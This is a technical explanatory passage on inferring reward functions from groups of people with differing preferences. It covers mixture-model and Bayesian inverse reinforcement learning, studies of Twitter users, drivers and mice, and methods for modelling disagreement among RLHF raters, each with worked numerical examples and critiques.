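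Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, give a more ambitious defence. They assume that person $i$ has the weights

$$w_i=w^*+\eta_i,$$

where $w^*$ is an underlying set of weights common to all, and the $\eta_i$ are random deviations, independent from one person to the next. Each person acts optimally for their own $w_i$. The goal is a policy that does well by $w^*$, which nobody follows exactly.

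Their argument starts from the feature matching described in the last section, which secures equal reward under any weights, including the unknown $w^*$. Maximum-entropy IRL on the pooled log matches the average totals of the whole population. It must therefore do about as well by $w^*$ as a policy that picks one person at random and copies them for the whole session. To guarantee a reward within $\varepsilon$ of that benchmark with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have long trajectories from

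$$n\ \ge\ \frac{72\,d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

people, where $d$ is the number of features. For ten features, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about a million. The figure is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer people may do in practice.

Copying a random person works well only if people's weights deviate little from $w^*$. Noothigattu and colleagues bound the expected loss, and the bound grows with the size of the deviations and the number of features. Adding more people does not eliminate the loss, because some will always act on distorted weights. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than copying a random person, even with unlimited data. In their construction, one option is a compromise, like a film that is half comedy and half drama. It is the best choice under the common weights, but most individuals lean one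 way or the other, so only a third choose it and the rest split equally between pure comedy and pure drama. They then add features to construct a second set of common weights that produces the same choice shares but has a different best option, so no algorithm can tell from the choices which set is the true one.

Where such ties do not arise, a method can do better than the average. For one-off choices with bell-shaped deviations, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the common weights that would produce the observed shares. In simulations with 500 people, this method found the best option nearly every time across a range of settings in which the most popular option was wrong. However, the theory depends on each person acting optimally for their own weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops an alternative for several demonstrators who are all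 imperfect.

None of this helps when groups' rewards really conflict, and Noothigattu and colleagues exclude people with "wildly divergent" rewards from the start. For example, groups A and B, with weights of +1.0 and −1.0, can be treated as deviating from a common weight of 0. But every policy is optimal for a weight of 0, including one that plays documentaries and clips at random and so gives each group its preferred video only half the time. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless because it applies to a reward function that neither group has.

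Noothigattu and colleagues also motivate the assumption with John Rawls's comparison between morality and grammar, in which people share the same rules but apply them imperfectly because of distraction or limited memory. On that view, deviations from the shared rules are mistakes, and averaging removes them. But a child who likes the army display less than an adult does has a different preference, not a mistaken view of what adults like.

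Part of the assumption can be checked, though. If deviations are independent from person to person, then knowing someone's group should not help to predict which way they deviate. Tests for a difference between groups therefore also test like-mindedness, and A and B fail them by a wide margin. Passing these tests is weaker evidence, because the groups that disagree may not be the ones the analyst has labels for.

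## How are groups found when nobody has labelled them?

If the video service never asked users their age, its log records who made each choice but not which group they belong to. The log can still provide evidence of groups if each user made several choices, because more users will choose the same way every time than a single group would produce. In an earlier example, half the choices came from people who take the documentary 95 per cent of the time and half from people who take it 51 per cent of the time. If every user chose only once, documentaries would have a 73 per cent share, which is exactly what a single group with a weight of 1.0 predicts. If every user chose five times, about 40 per cent would pick the documentary all five times, compared with only 21 per cent in a single group.

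A mixture model turns that evidence into estimates. It assumes that there are $K$ groups, that group $k$ makes up a share $\rho_k$ of the population and has its own weights $\theta_k$, and that each trajectory $\tau_i$ comes from one of the groups. The analyst looks for the shares and weights that maximise

$$\ln L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,P(\tau_i\mid\theta_k),$$

where $P(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)$ is the product of the softmax probabilities of the actions in the trajectory. The transition probabilities multiply every group's term by the same factor, so they don't affect the sorting. The same likelihood works for people who compare two AI answers, the subject of the next section.

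The analyst has to decide what counts as one trajectory. If each evening is a trajectory, the same user can belong to the documentary group on Monday and the clip group on Friday. If a trajectory is the user's whole history, each user belongs to only one group.

### Assigning and refitting

The sum inside the logarithm makes the likelihood awkward to maximise directly, because the best weights for one group depend on which users the other groups account for. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, handled this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for data with missing labels. It starts from a guess at the shares and weights and then alternates between two steps. The E-step calculates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group:

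$$z_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\,P(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)}{\sum_{j}\rho_j\,P(\tau_i\mid\theta_j)}.$$

Suppose a population is split equally between a documentary group with a weight of +1 and a clip group with a weight of −1, and a user picks four documentaries and one clip. Each documentary multiplies the odds that the user belongs to the documentary group by $e$, and each clip divides them by $e$. The odds are therefore $e^3$ to 1, which is a probability of $e^3/(1+e^3)$, or about 0.95. For a user who picks three documentaries and two clips, the probability is only 0.73. If the documentary group made up a tenth of the population instead of half, the first user's probability would fall to 0.69.

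In the M-step, each group's new share is its average membership probability, and its new weights come from an ordinary IRL fit in which every trajectory counts in proportion to $z_{ik}$. Suppose four users picked 4, 3, 1 and 0 documentaries in five choices each. With starting weights of +1 for the documentary group and −1 for the clip group, their probabilities of belonging to the documentary group are 0.95, 0.73, 0.05 and 0.01. The refit changes the documentary group's weight to 0.83 and the clip group's to −1.57, and lowers the documentary group's share to 43 per cent. With these values, the user who picked three documentaries belongs to the documentary group with probability 0.87, up from 0.73. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and the analyst stops when the values barely change between rounds.

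The fitted groups help with new users, who have too little recorded behaviour for an individual estimate. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues apply the E-step to the new user's trajectory to get the probability of membership in each group, then average the groups' reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. For the user with four documentaries in five, the averaged weight is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or about 0.9. If the groups' rewards are in the same unit, the best policy for this average has the highest expected reward given the uncertainty about membership.

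The first test of the sorting used a small grid with puddles. Five trajectories came from a simulated walker who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. EM was set to find five groups, but it returned two distinct policies and three copies, and it split the ambiguous routes between groups. In the second test, a person drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway, imitating four styles in turn: a safe driver, a student who avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road, a "demolition" driver who hits every car but stays on the road, and a "nasty" one who hits every car and doesn't mind leaving the road. The reward features were speed, collisions and visits off the road, and EM was set to find six groups. For a new drive in the student style, the mixture led to a policy with a much higher reward than learning from the new drive alone or from all the drives pooled.

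The highway test is good evidence that unlabelled groups are worth separating when they exist. It can't show that drivers fall into such groups, because one person acted out all four styles on purpose. In the model, every difference between groups also comes from their aims. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on learning from several experts instead assumed that the experts all want the same thing and differ only in reliability.

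### Where the search starts

The groups EM finds depend on its starting weights. If both groups start with a weight of 0, every user belongs to each with probability one half, both refits return the pooled weight, and the groups never separate. Random starting weights avoid this problem, but EM can still stop at a poor division of users that no small change improves.

*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) measured how much this matters. The method adds up the features along each trajectory, clusters the trajectories by these totals using k-means, and fits a reward function to each cluster. EM then starts from those reward functions. The test used 100 randomly generated grids, with 100 trajectories for fitting and another 100 for testing. Simulated walkers crossed the grids from bottom to top, each preferring one of three kinds of terrain.

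EM needed about 3 rounds from the prepared start and 17 from a random one. Both predicted the test trajectories almost equally well, with average negative log-likelihoods of 19.65 and 20.05, a difference well within the margins of error. But the sorting error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.03 with the prepared start and 0.13 with the random one. Walkers who acted on the inferred reward functions would lose 3.7 in reward with the prepared start and 6.8 with the random one. With the prepared start, EM did about as well as a fit that used the true labels.

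Good prediction on new data is not enough to show that the groups are right. An analyst with real users has no true labels, but can run EM from many starting points and check whether the same users end up together. If two runs with nearly equal likelihoods divide the users differently, the logged behaviour is not enough to tell which grouping is right.

Snoswell and colleagues ran this kind of check on taxi routes in Porto, on a road network of 292,604 segments. They described each route by road type, number of lanes and part of the city, and fitted three groups to 1,000 trips at a time. The inferred rewards were largely similar however EM was started, with a few exceptions, and the fitted models predicted held-out trips about equally well. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the drivers appeared to share a preference for roads with higher speed limits, and the remaining groups differed in the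 districts and road types they favoured. Because all these fits used three groups, the comparison tests how to start EM but not whether Porto has three kinds of driver.

### How many groups?

Extra groups, like extra weights, improve the fit whether or not they are real, so analysts can't choose $K$ from the fit alone. They can instead penalise each extra parameter. Under the Bayesian information criterion, one of the options that Snoswell and colleagues list, an extra group is worth adding only if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds $\ln N$ for each parameter it adds, where $N$ is the number of users. With one feature, a second group adds two parameters, a weight and a share, so for 100 users twice the gain must exceed $2 \ln 100 \approx 9.2$. Another option is to choose the $K$ that best predicts held-out trajectories. Some analysts plot the fit against $K$ and look for an "elbow",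 the point after which further groups help little, but people can disagree about where it is if the curve bends gently.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) infers the number of groups from the data by adding a Dirichlet process to Bayesian IRL. A Dirichlet process is a prior over ways of dividing users into groups, with no upper limit on the number of groups. Suppose we add users one at a time. After $n$ users, the next one joins a group of $n_k$ members with probability $n_k/(n+\alpha)$ and starts a new group with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. The program multiplies each of these probabilities by the likelihood of the user's choices under that group's reward function. For a new group, whose reward weights are unknown, it averages the likelihood over the prior for the weights.

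Suppose that nine users have arrived, six in a group with a weight of +1 and three in a group with a weight of −1. Suppose also that $\alpha$ is 1 and that the prior is uniform over the probability of choosing the documentary. A tenth user who picked four documentaries out of five joins the +1 group with probability 0.91, joins the −1 group with probability 0.02, and starts a new group with probability 0.07. If the tenth user had picked 20 documentaries out of 20, they would most likely start a new group, with probability 0.81, because someone with a weight of +1 would almost never be so consistent. A program reassigns users this way many times, and the analyst records how often each number of groups occurs.

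Choi and Kim report that their method outperformed earlier ones on several test problems. The groups it finds still depend on the analyst's assumptions. With $\alpha$ at 1, the prior alone gives an expected 5 or so groups among 100 users and about 10 among 10,000. A very wide prior over weights makes new groups rarer. Like other Bayesian IRL methods, it also requires a lot of computation.

### Fitting without a simulator

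The EM procedure of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues needs a table of transition probabilities or a simulator, and it has to plan again whenever the weights change. Nobody has such a table for a social network. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs only a fixed log.

The method relies on the fact that someone who is already doing as well as possible can't gain from a small change in behaviour. Suppose that reposting slightly more readily would raise the total popularity of a user's reposts by 2 units but reduce the total time between them by 3. If the user is at an optimum, the gain and the loss must cancel, so $2\theta_1=3\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights on popularity and spacing. If the weights add up to 1, they must be 0.6 for popularity and 0.4 for spacing.

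In practice the program first fits a policy to the user's log, typically a small neural network that predicts the next action. It then estimates from the same log how a small change in each of the network's parameters would alter the expected total of each feature. These estimates form a matrix $\hat G$, with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. With the true matrix, the right weights would satisfy $G\theta=0$. The estimates contain sampling error, so the program looks for the weights that come closest, paying less attention to the entries it knows least well:

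$$\min_{\theta\ge 0,\ \sum_m\theta_m=1}\ (\hat G\theta)^{\top}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat G\theta)\big]^{-1}(\hat G\theta).$$

For several groups, Ramponi and colleagues put this fit inside EM. They assign users, rather than individual trajectories, to groups, so the log must identify who produced each trajectory, and the analyst must fix $K$ in advance. On a puddle grid, the method took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 61 to 93 for the 2011 method, and sorted the simulated walkers more accurately. Two of the walkers avoided the puddles, one by always going round the top and the other by always going round the bottom. The method put them in the same group, but it recovered their common reward function only when it used both walkers' data, because either route alone left the weights uncertain.

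The speed depends on strong assumptions. The user must be at an optimum for the listed features, within the family of policies the network can represent. No weight can be negative, so the analyst has to decide beforehand whether users like or dislike each feature.

### Fourteen Twitter accounts

Ramponi and colleagues applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts. They collected the 468,304 tweets that the 5,745 accounts followed by these users posted between November 2018 and the end of January 2019. At each tweet the user either reposts it or doesn't. The reward has three features: the popularity of a reposted tweet (the average of its likes and reposts, scaled), the number of reposts among the last ten tweets the user saw, and the time since the last repost. With $K$ set to 3, they obtained these groups:

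| Group | Popularity | Number of reposts | Time since last repost | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 4 |

They describe group 1 as standard users who like to repost popular tweets often, and group 2 as people who use the network little and don't want to repost too often. They looked up the accounts in group 3 and found a bot, a company and two human-resources managers, which fits an interest in popular content. Time since the last repost has a positive weight in every group, so the weights alone can't show that group 1 wants to repost often and that group 2, which has a larger weight on this feature, does not.

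A bigger problem is that nobody recorded which tweets the users saw, so the researchers assumed that each user saw any given tweet with probability 0.01. That leaves roughly 330 tweets per account on average, if the accounts mostly followed different people. A tweet the user never saw can therefore enter the data as one they declined to repost. Someone who reads every tweet from a few friends and ignores everyone else would appear to have odd tastes.

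Ramponi and colleagues' main outside evidence for the groups was what they knew about the accounts. They compared the groups' average numbers of followers, accounts followed and reposts, although the number of reposts is close to what the model had already used. Their finding that all four accounts in group 3 were commercial is more independent. If these were the only commercial accounts among the 14, a random choice of four would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of picking them all. But the researchers describe inspecting only group 3, and the match means much less if some of the other ten accounts were commercial too.

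Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, present the Twitter results again, with the same 14 accounts and identical weights, so the two papers amount to one study. Likmeta and colleagues know of only one earlier use of IRL on such a problem, a 2014 study of Reddit users by Das and Lavoie.

### Ten drivers

Likmeta and colleagues checked their groups more thoroughly in a study of ten people who drove on a simulated motorway for about five and a half hours in total. The features were keeping to the right when the lane was free, avoiding lane changes, and keeping a distance from the car ahead, which in this simulator also let drivers go faster. When the drivers were divided into four groups, three cared mainly about keeping right (0.76) and somewhat about distance (0.24), five cared almost entirely about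 distance (0.91), and the other two were each in a group of their own.

When the researchers allowed more than four groups, the extra groups had nearly the same weights as existing ones, which suggests that four were enough. They also scored every driver under each group's reward function, and the group's own members scored better than the other drivers. This is partly because the method had assigned drivers to the reward functions that best explained their behaviour. In a more useful comparison, the researchers sorted the drivers again using k-means on each driver's feature totals and got different groups, one of which combined the three careful drivers with two of the fast ones. The groups therefore depend on whether the analyst sorts drivers by what they did or by the rewards inferred from it.

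The two single-driver groups are doubtful. Their drivers were the only two who never moved to a lane on their left. They may have disliked overtaking or been unsure of the controls, and the reward function would look similar either way. One driver's reward function has a weight of 1.00 on keeping right and zero on the other features. Likmeta and colleagues warn that weights this extreme usually come from badly chosen reward features.

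### Sorting behaviour before fitting rewards

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group the trajectories before fitting any reward functions, whereas EM does both together. They train a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that stretches of the same trajectory get more similar lists than stretches of different trajectories. They then link each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and look for densely connected clusters, which doesn't require a value of $K$. Finally, they fit a separate reward function to each cluster. Because the steps are separate, the analyst can tell whether a poor result came from the grouping or the reward fit.

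They tested this on five simulated robot tasks, with 100 trajectories from each of three or six trained policies. The table shows how well the clusters matched the policies, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Ess-InfoGAIL is a recent method that sorts trajectories and learns rewards at the same time. It used labels for a small number of the trajectories.

| Task (number of policies) | Behaviour first, number not given | Ess-InfoGAIL, true number given | k-means on raw trajectories, true number given |
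|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (6) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Pusher (6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

So k-means already sorted the trajectories perfectly on two of the tasks. Not needing $K$ is a clearer advantage, since Ess-InfoGAIL's score on the Hopper task fell from 1.00 to 0.58 when it assumed six groups, and to 0.42 when it assumed twelve.

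On the Reacher task, in which a jointed arm brings its fingertip to a target, the behaviour-first method found twelve clusters instead of six because it split each policy's trajectories by whether the elbow bent up or down. Mone and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the method found real structure that the experimenters hadn't planned. For an analyst who wants to know what people want, the split is a mistake, because the true reward depended only on the fingertip's position. The twelve inferred reward functions had an average distance of 0.71 from the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. When the researchers combined the two elbow versions for each target, the distance fell to 0.54.

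In a video app, the same approach could separate people who search for documentaries from people who scroll until one appears, even though both want documentaries. Ramponi and colleagues' method would group them together if it worked as it did on the puddle grid. An analyst who clusters by behaviour first should therefore compare the fitted reward functions and merge clusters whose rewards agree.

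Another design lets the groups share part of the reward function. Suppose all users agree on how informative and how amusing each video is, but differ in how much they care about each quality. The reward of group $k$ is then

$$r_k(s,a)=\sum_m w_{km}\,v_m(s,a),$$

where the value definitions $v_m$ are common to everyone and each group has only its own weights $w_{km}$. With 20 measured features, two qualities and four groups, this takes 48 numbers instead of 80, and the groups become easier to compare. But the agreement is an assumption. If two groups have different ideas of what is informative, the model can only represent this as a difference in how much they care about being informed.

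### When the aim changes partway through

The methods so far give each trajectory a single reward function. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, abbreviated PRISM, let the reward function change from one action to the next. A small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, gives each aim a probability $g_k$ at every step. The program combines this with the action itself:

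$$P(z_t=k)=\frac{g_k(t)\,P(a_t\mid s_t,\theta_k)}{\sum_j g_j(t)\,P(a_t\mid s_t,\theta_j)}.$$

Suppose that after two hours of viewing the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the aim with a weight of −1, which favours clips, and 0.1 to the aim with a weight of +1, which favours documentaries. If the user then picks a documentary, the probability of the documentary aim rises only to 0.23. Early in the evening, when both aims were equally likely, the same pick would have raised it to 0.73. As in ordinary EM, the program then refits each reward function, weighting the user's choices by these probabilities.

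The main test used ten thirsty mice that explored a maze of 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. Their recorded movements form 238 trajectories of 500 steps. With three aims, the method found one reward function that leads to the water, one that leads back to the entrance, and one with no clear target, which Sheng and colleagues call exploration. In five-fold cross-validation, its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for the best earlier method. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, the observed moves were about 8 per cent more probable under the new model. The switches between aims coincided with visits to the water port and the entrance. The researchers chose three aims partly by judgement. The fit kept improving as they added aims, although it levelled off from four, and they wanted to compare their results with earlier work that had used three.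 They also report that, in recordings of people guiding a robot arm, the method separated approaching, grasping, carrying and idling.

Likmeta and colleagues used daily records from 1946 to 2010 to look for slower changes in the reward weights of the operator who controls the outflow of Lake Como in Italy. When they divided the record into five periods, the weight on avoiding floods was 0.33 from 1960 to 1988 and 0.94 from 1989 to 2002. From 2003 the weight shifted to drought (0.59) and water supply (0.41). The 1989 change followed a record flood in 1987, and the 2003 change coincided with severe droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. These events are useful outside evidence that something changed. The researchers chose five periods partly because they were the easiest to interpret, and they could not explain why the flood period begins in 1989 rather than 1988.

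If half of a service's user sessions fall in a documentary group and half in a clip group, the service may have two kinds of user, or one kind who likes documentaries on weekdays and clips at weekends. We can distinguish these cases by checking which sessions share a user identifier. Nearly all of a person's sessions fall in the same group if there are two fixed kinds of user, but two sessions by the same person do so only about half the time if everyone shares the same two moods.

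### What a group found in a log can mean

Sorting users into groups by their choices makes the groups look different even when all the users have the same preferences. Suppose 200 users have no preference between documentaries and clips, and each chooses between the two five times. An analyst puts everyone who chose three or more documentaries in one group and everyone else in another. On average, each group has 100 users, and documentaries make up 69 per cent of choices in the first and 31 per cent in the second. The fitted weights are +0.79 and −0.79. The test for known groups from the last section gives about 144, far above its threshold of 3.8. That test isn't valid here because it assumes that somebody defined the groups before looking at the choices.

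A fairer test is to assign each user to a group using half of their choices and then compare the groups on the other half. In this example, the remaining choices would split evenly in both groups. The analyst can also simulate logs from a single pooled reward function, fit two groups to each log, and check how often using two groups improves the fit as much as it does in the real log.

Groups that pass these tests may still differ in how consistently they choose rather than in what they want, just as known groups may. If the model has several features and one group's weights are all about three times another's, a difference in consistency is the more likely explanation, perhaps because one group is more skilled or pays more attention.

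Circumstances can also put people with the same aims into different groups. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a Porto taxi driver may pick a route because the passenger asked for the cheapest or the fastest one. A group of trips might then reflect the passengers' preferences, while the driver had none. Similarly, when a log omits what users were offered, as it did on Twitter, a "clip group" may consist of users to whom the recommender mostly offered clips.

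A mixture also returns separate groups even when tastes vary smoothly. If users' weights follow a single bell curve, a two-group model will split it into a lower and an upper part and, with enough data, will predict better than one pooled weight. The two groups are a convenient summary, much like dividing people into short and tall. The hierarchical model from the last section describes such users better, so the analyst should compare the mixture with that model as well as with the pooled fit.

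Groups found this way also need not match any group that people would recognise. Suppose that 70 per cent of users under 30 and 30 per cent of older users prefer documentaries, and that the two age groups are equally large. Sorting users perfectly by taste would then produce a documentary group in which 30 per cent of the members are 30 or over. If the service labelled this group "young users", it would be wrong about the age of those older members and would leave out the 30 per cent of young users who prefer clips.

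## What do choices between two AI answers reveal about groups?

Companies that train chatbots show a person, called a rater, a prompt and two answers, and ask which answer is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these picks as training data. In the usual procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers first train a language model on example answers, then fit a reward model to the raters' picks, and finally train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

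One example comes from PRISM, a public collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. A rater asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was correct, or because it was longer or more cautious. Separating these reasons requires many choices between answers that differ in different ways.

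### From picks to rewards

The standard model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

This is the softmax choice rule with two actions and a choice consistency of 1. The prompt and the two answers are the situation, and the rater's choice is the action. Nothing follows the choice, so the analyst needs neither a discount factor nor a table of transition probabilities. If raters choose one answer 73 times out of 100, its reward is 1.0 higher than the other's, as with the documentary and the clip.

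Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat every prompt as a separate decision of this kind. In a real conversation, an answer affects what the person asks next. When a rater picks an answer because it will lead somewhere useful, these methods raise the estimated reward of the answer itself, much as ignoring the second screen raised the weight on documentaries.

In a typical reward model, a language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 in one common model), and a final layer computes their weighted sum, which is the reward. Fitting the weights amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' numbers. As with the museum topics, only differences in reward affect the predictions, so the choices can't show whether a group finds both answers excellent or both useless.

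### One reward model for raters who disagree

If 60 per cent of raters like concise answers, 40 per cent like detailed ones, and everyone picks their preferred kind 90 per cent of the time, concise answers win 58 per cent of comparisons. A single reward model scores concise answers 0.32 higher than detailed ones, although the true difference is +2.2 for one group and −2.2 for the other.

Training the chatbot can turn this small lead into a large one. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus $\tau$ times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its earlier version. The best policy under this objective multiplies the earlier odds of a concise answer by $e^{0.32/\tau}$. If the earlier version wrote concise and detailed answers equally often and $\tau$ is 0.1, the trained chatbot writes concise answers 96 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent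 of people like detail.

The 58 per cent could also come from raters who all share a slight preference for concise answers and choose with some randomness. In that case, giving everyone concise answers would do little harm.

Without group labels, the analyst needs several picks from each rater to tell these cases apart, as in the video log. If each rater compares a concise and a detailed answer twice, the two picks match 82 per cent of the time when there are two groups, but only 51 per cent of the time when everyone has the same slight preference. An anonymous rater number is enough to link each person's picks. If the analyst knows who belongs to which group, one pick per rater is enough, because one group will choose concise answers 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Dropping a few careless raters is unlikely to remove the noise, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*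 (2026) finds that raters are inconsistent to varying degrees, with no separate set of bad raters.

### A latent variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user $u$ a hidden list of numbers $z$ and let the reward depend on it, as $r(x,y,z)$. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's picks $D_u$ and returns a probability distribution $q(z\mid D_u)$. A second network uses a draw from this distribution to score answers. The training procedure maximises

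$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\ln P(\text{picks of }u\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is a prior and KL measures how far the encoder's distribution is from it. The first term favours values of $z$ that predict the user's picks. The second keeps $z$ close to the prior unless the picks give a reason to move it. The encoder does roughly the work of the E-step in expectation-maximisation, but it places users on a continuous scale and needs no fixed number of groups.

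Poddar and colleagues tested this on two sets of language data with constructed users. In the first, two users ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about the order of the middle two. Where they disagreed, a single Bradley-Terry model predicted 63 per cent of their picks, and the new method predicted 100 per cent. The second set used existing scores of AI answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One "user" always picked the more helpful answer, and the other always picked the more honest one. The new method raised accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent with a small language model and from 47 to 76 per cent with a larger one, which they trained only once. With four such users, accuracy rose from 53 to 61 per cent.

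For the two-user test, Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the users disagreed. Any single prediction is therefore right for one user and wrong for the other, so the baseline scores 50 per cent if both users count equally. The 75 per cent result still shows that a few choices can reveal which of two opposed rules a person follows. Real people agree on many pairs, so the gain over a single model would be smaller for them.

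The method needs two to eight answers from a new user. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions gave the same performance with half as many questions.

### Clustering the raters

A simpler remedy is to sort raters into a few groups and fit a reward model to each. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) describe a joint version, in which each rater belongs to the group whose reward model best explains their picks. They tested the idea on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, a dataset that records which paid worker made each pick. In the experiment, however, they learned a list of numbers for each of 21 workers along with a reward model, split the workers into two clusters by these numbers, and fitted a separate reward model to each cluster.

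The single model picked the preferred summary 52.1 per cent of the time, and the two cluster models 53.2 and 52.7 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that clustering brings the models closer to the workers' preferences, but they give no margins of error, and even with 10,000 test comparisons the sampling error would be about half a percentage point. They also report the single model's accuracy only for all workers combined, so we can't tell whether it did worse on either cluster than that cluster's own model.

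The evidence for the clusters is weak too. With eight numbers per worker, Shashidhar and colleagues point to three pairs of workers with similarities between 0.75 and 0.80, where 1 means the same direction. But 21 workers form 210 pairs, and if the numbers were random draws centred on zero, about two pairs would reach 0.75. With sixteen numbers per worker, the researchers point to different pairs.

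### A new person's reward from a few examples

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) feed some of a new person's picks into a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It predicts the person's next pick without retraining, and the person isn't assigned to an existing group. They prove that a simple version of this network stays biased for some people no matter how many picks it receives.

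An example with one feature shows why. Score each pick +1 if the person chooses the more detailed answer and −1 if not. The average score can never exceed 1, so it is 0.46 for someone with a weight of 1 on detail and only 0.96 for someone with a weight of 4. The simple network in effect multiplies this average by a fixed number. A multiplier of about 2.2 gives the correct weight for the first person, but gives 2.1 instead of 4 for the second.

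The difficulty lies in how the simple network summarises the picks. Sun and colleagues present it as a limit of pairwise choices themselves, even for more powerful networks, but the proof doesn't establish that. Someone with a weight of 4 picks the detailed answer 98.2 per cent of the time, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation, $\ln(0.982/0.018)$, recovers that weight. Strong preferences are also hard to measure from a small sample in any model.

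They solve this by adding response times. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people choose faster when one option is much better, and the average score divided by the average time is proportional to the difference in reward. The researchers tested a small language model on simulated people whose weights came from a different distribution from those in its training data. Its accuracy was 69 per cent with picks alone and 88 per cent with times added. For simulated people like those in training, adding times lowered accuracy slightly, from 93 to 91 per cent.

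The test with real people used 42 participants who chose between pairs of foods. Adding response times raised accuracy from 63 to 71 per cent given 16 examples from participants held out of training, and from 58 to 61 per cent given four. Foods are quick to look at, but the time someone takes to compare two long AI answers also depends on how much there is to read, so the same calculation could treat slow reading as a sign of a weak preference.

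### Measuring the spread of rewards

Another approach leaves raters unidentified and estimates how widely their rewards for an answer vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from a model in which the reward of each answer follows a bell curve with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

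where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving the two rewards closer together, as with the 0.32 above. This model can instead keep the means apart and widen the spread. But doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. Picks alone therefore can't determine the size of the spread.

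Fang and colleagues add two anchor labels to each answer, one for whether its reward exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. The chances of exceeding the two thresholds give two equations, which can be solved for the reward's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer's reward has an 84 per cent chance of exceeding 0 and a 50 per cent chance of exceeding 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69 and 50 per cent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

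They trained models on four collections of comparisons with split votes and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs with an agreed better answer. When trained on the MultiPref collection, Bradley-Terry was 72 per cent accurate, the bell-curve model without anchors 73 per cent, and the versions with anchors 78 to 82 per cent. When trained on HelpSteer3, Bradley-Terry and the bell-curve model without anchors both reached 79 per cent, and the anchored versions 80 to 84 per cent. On a second benchmark, one of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored 58.2 per cent, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3.

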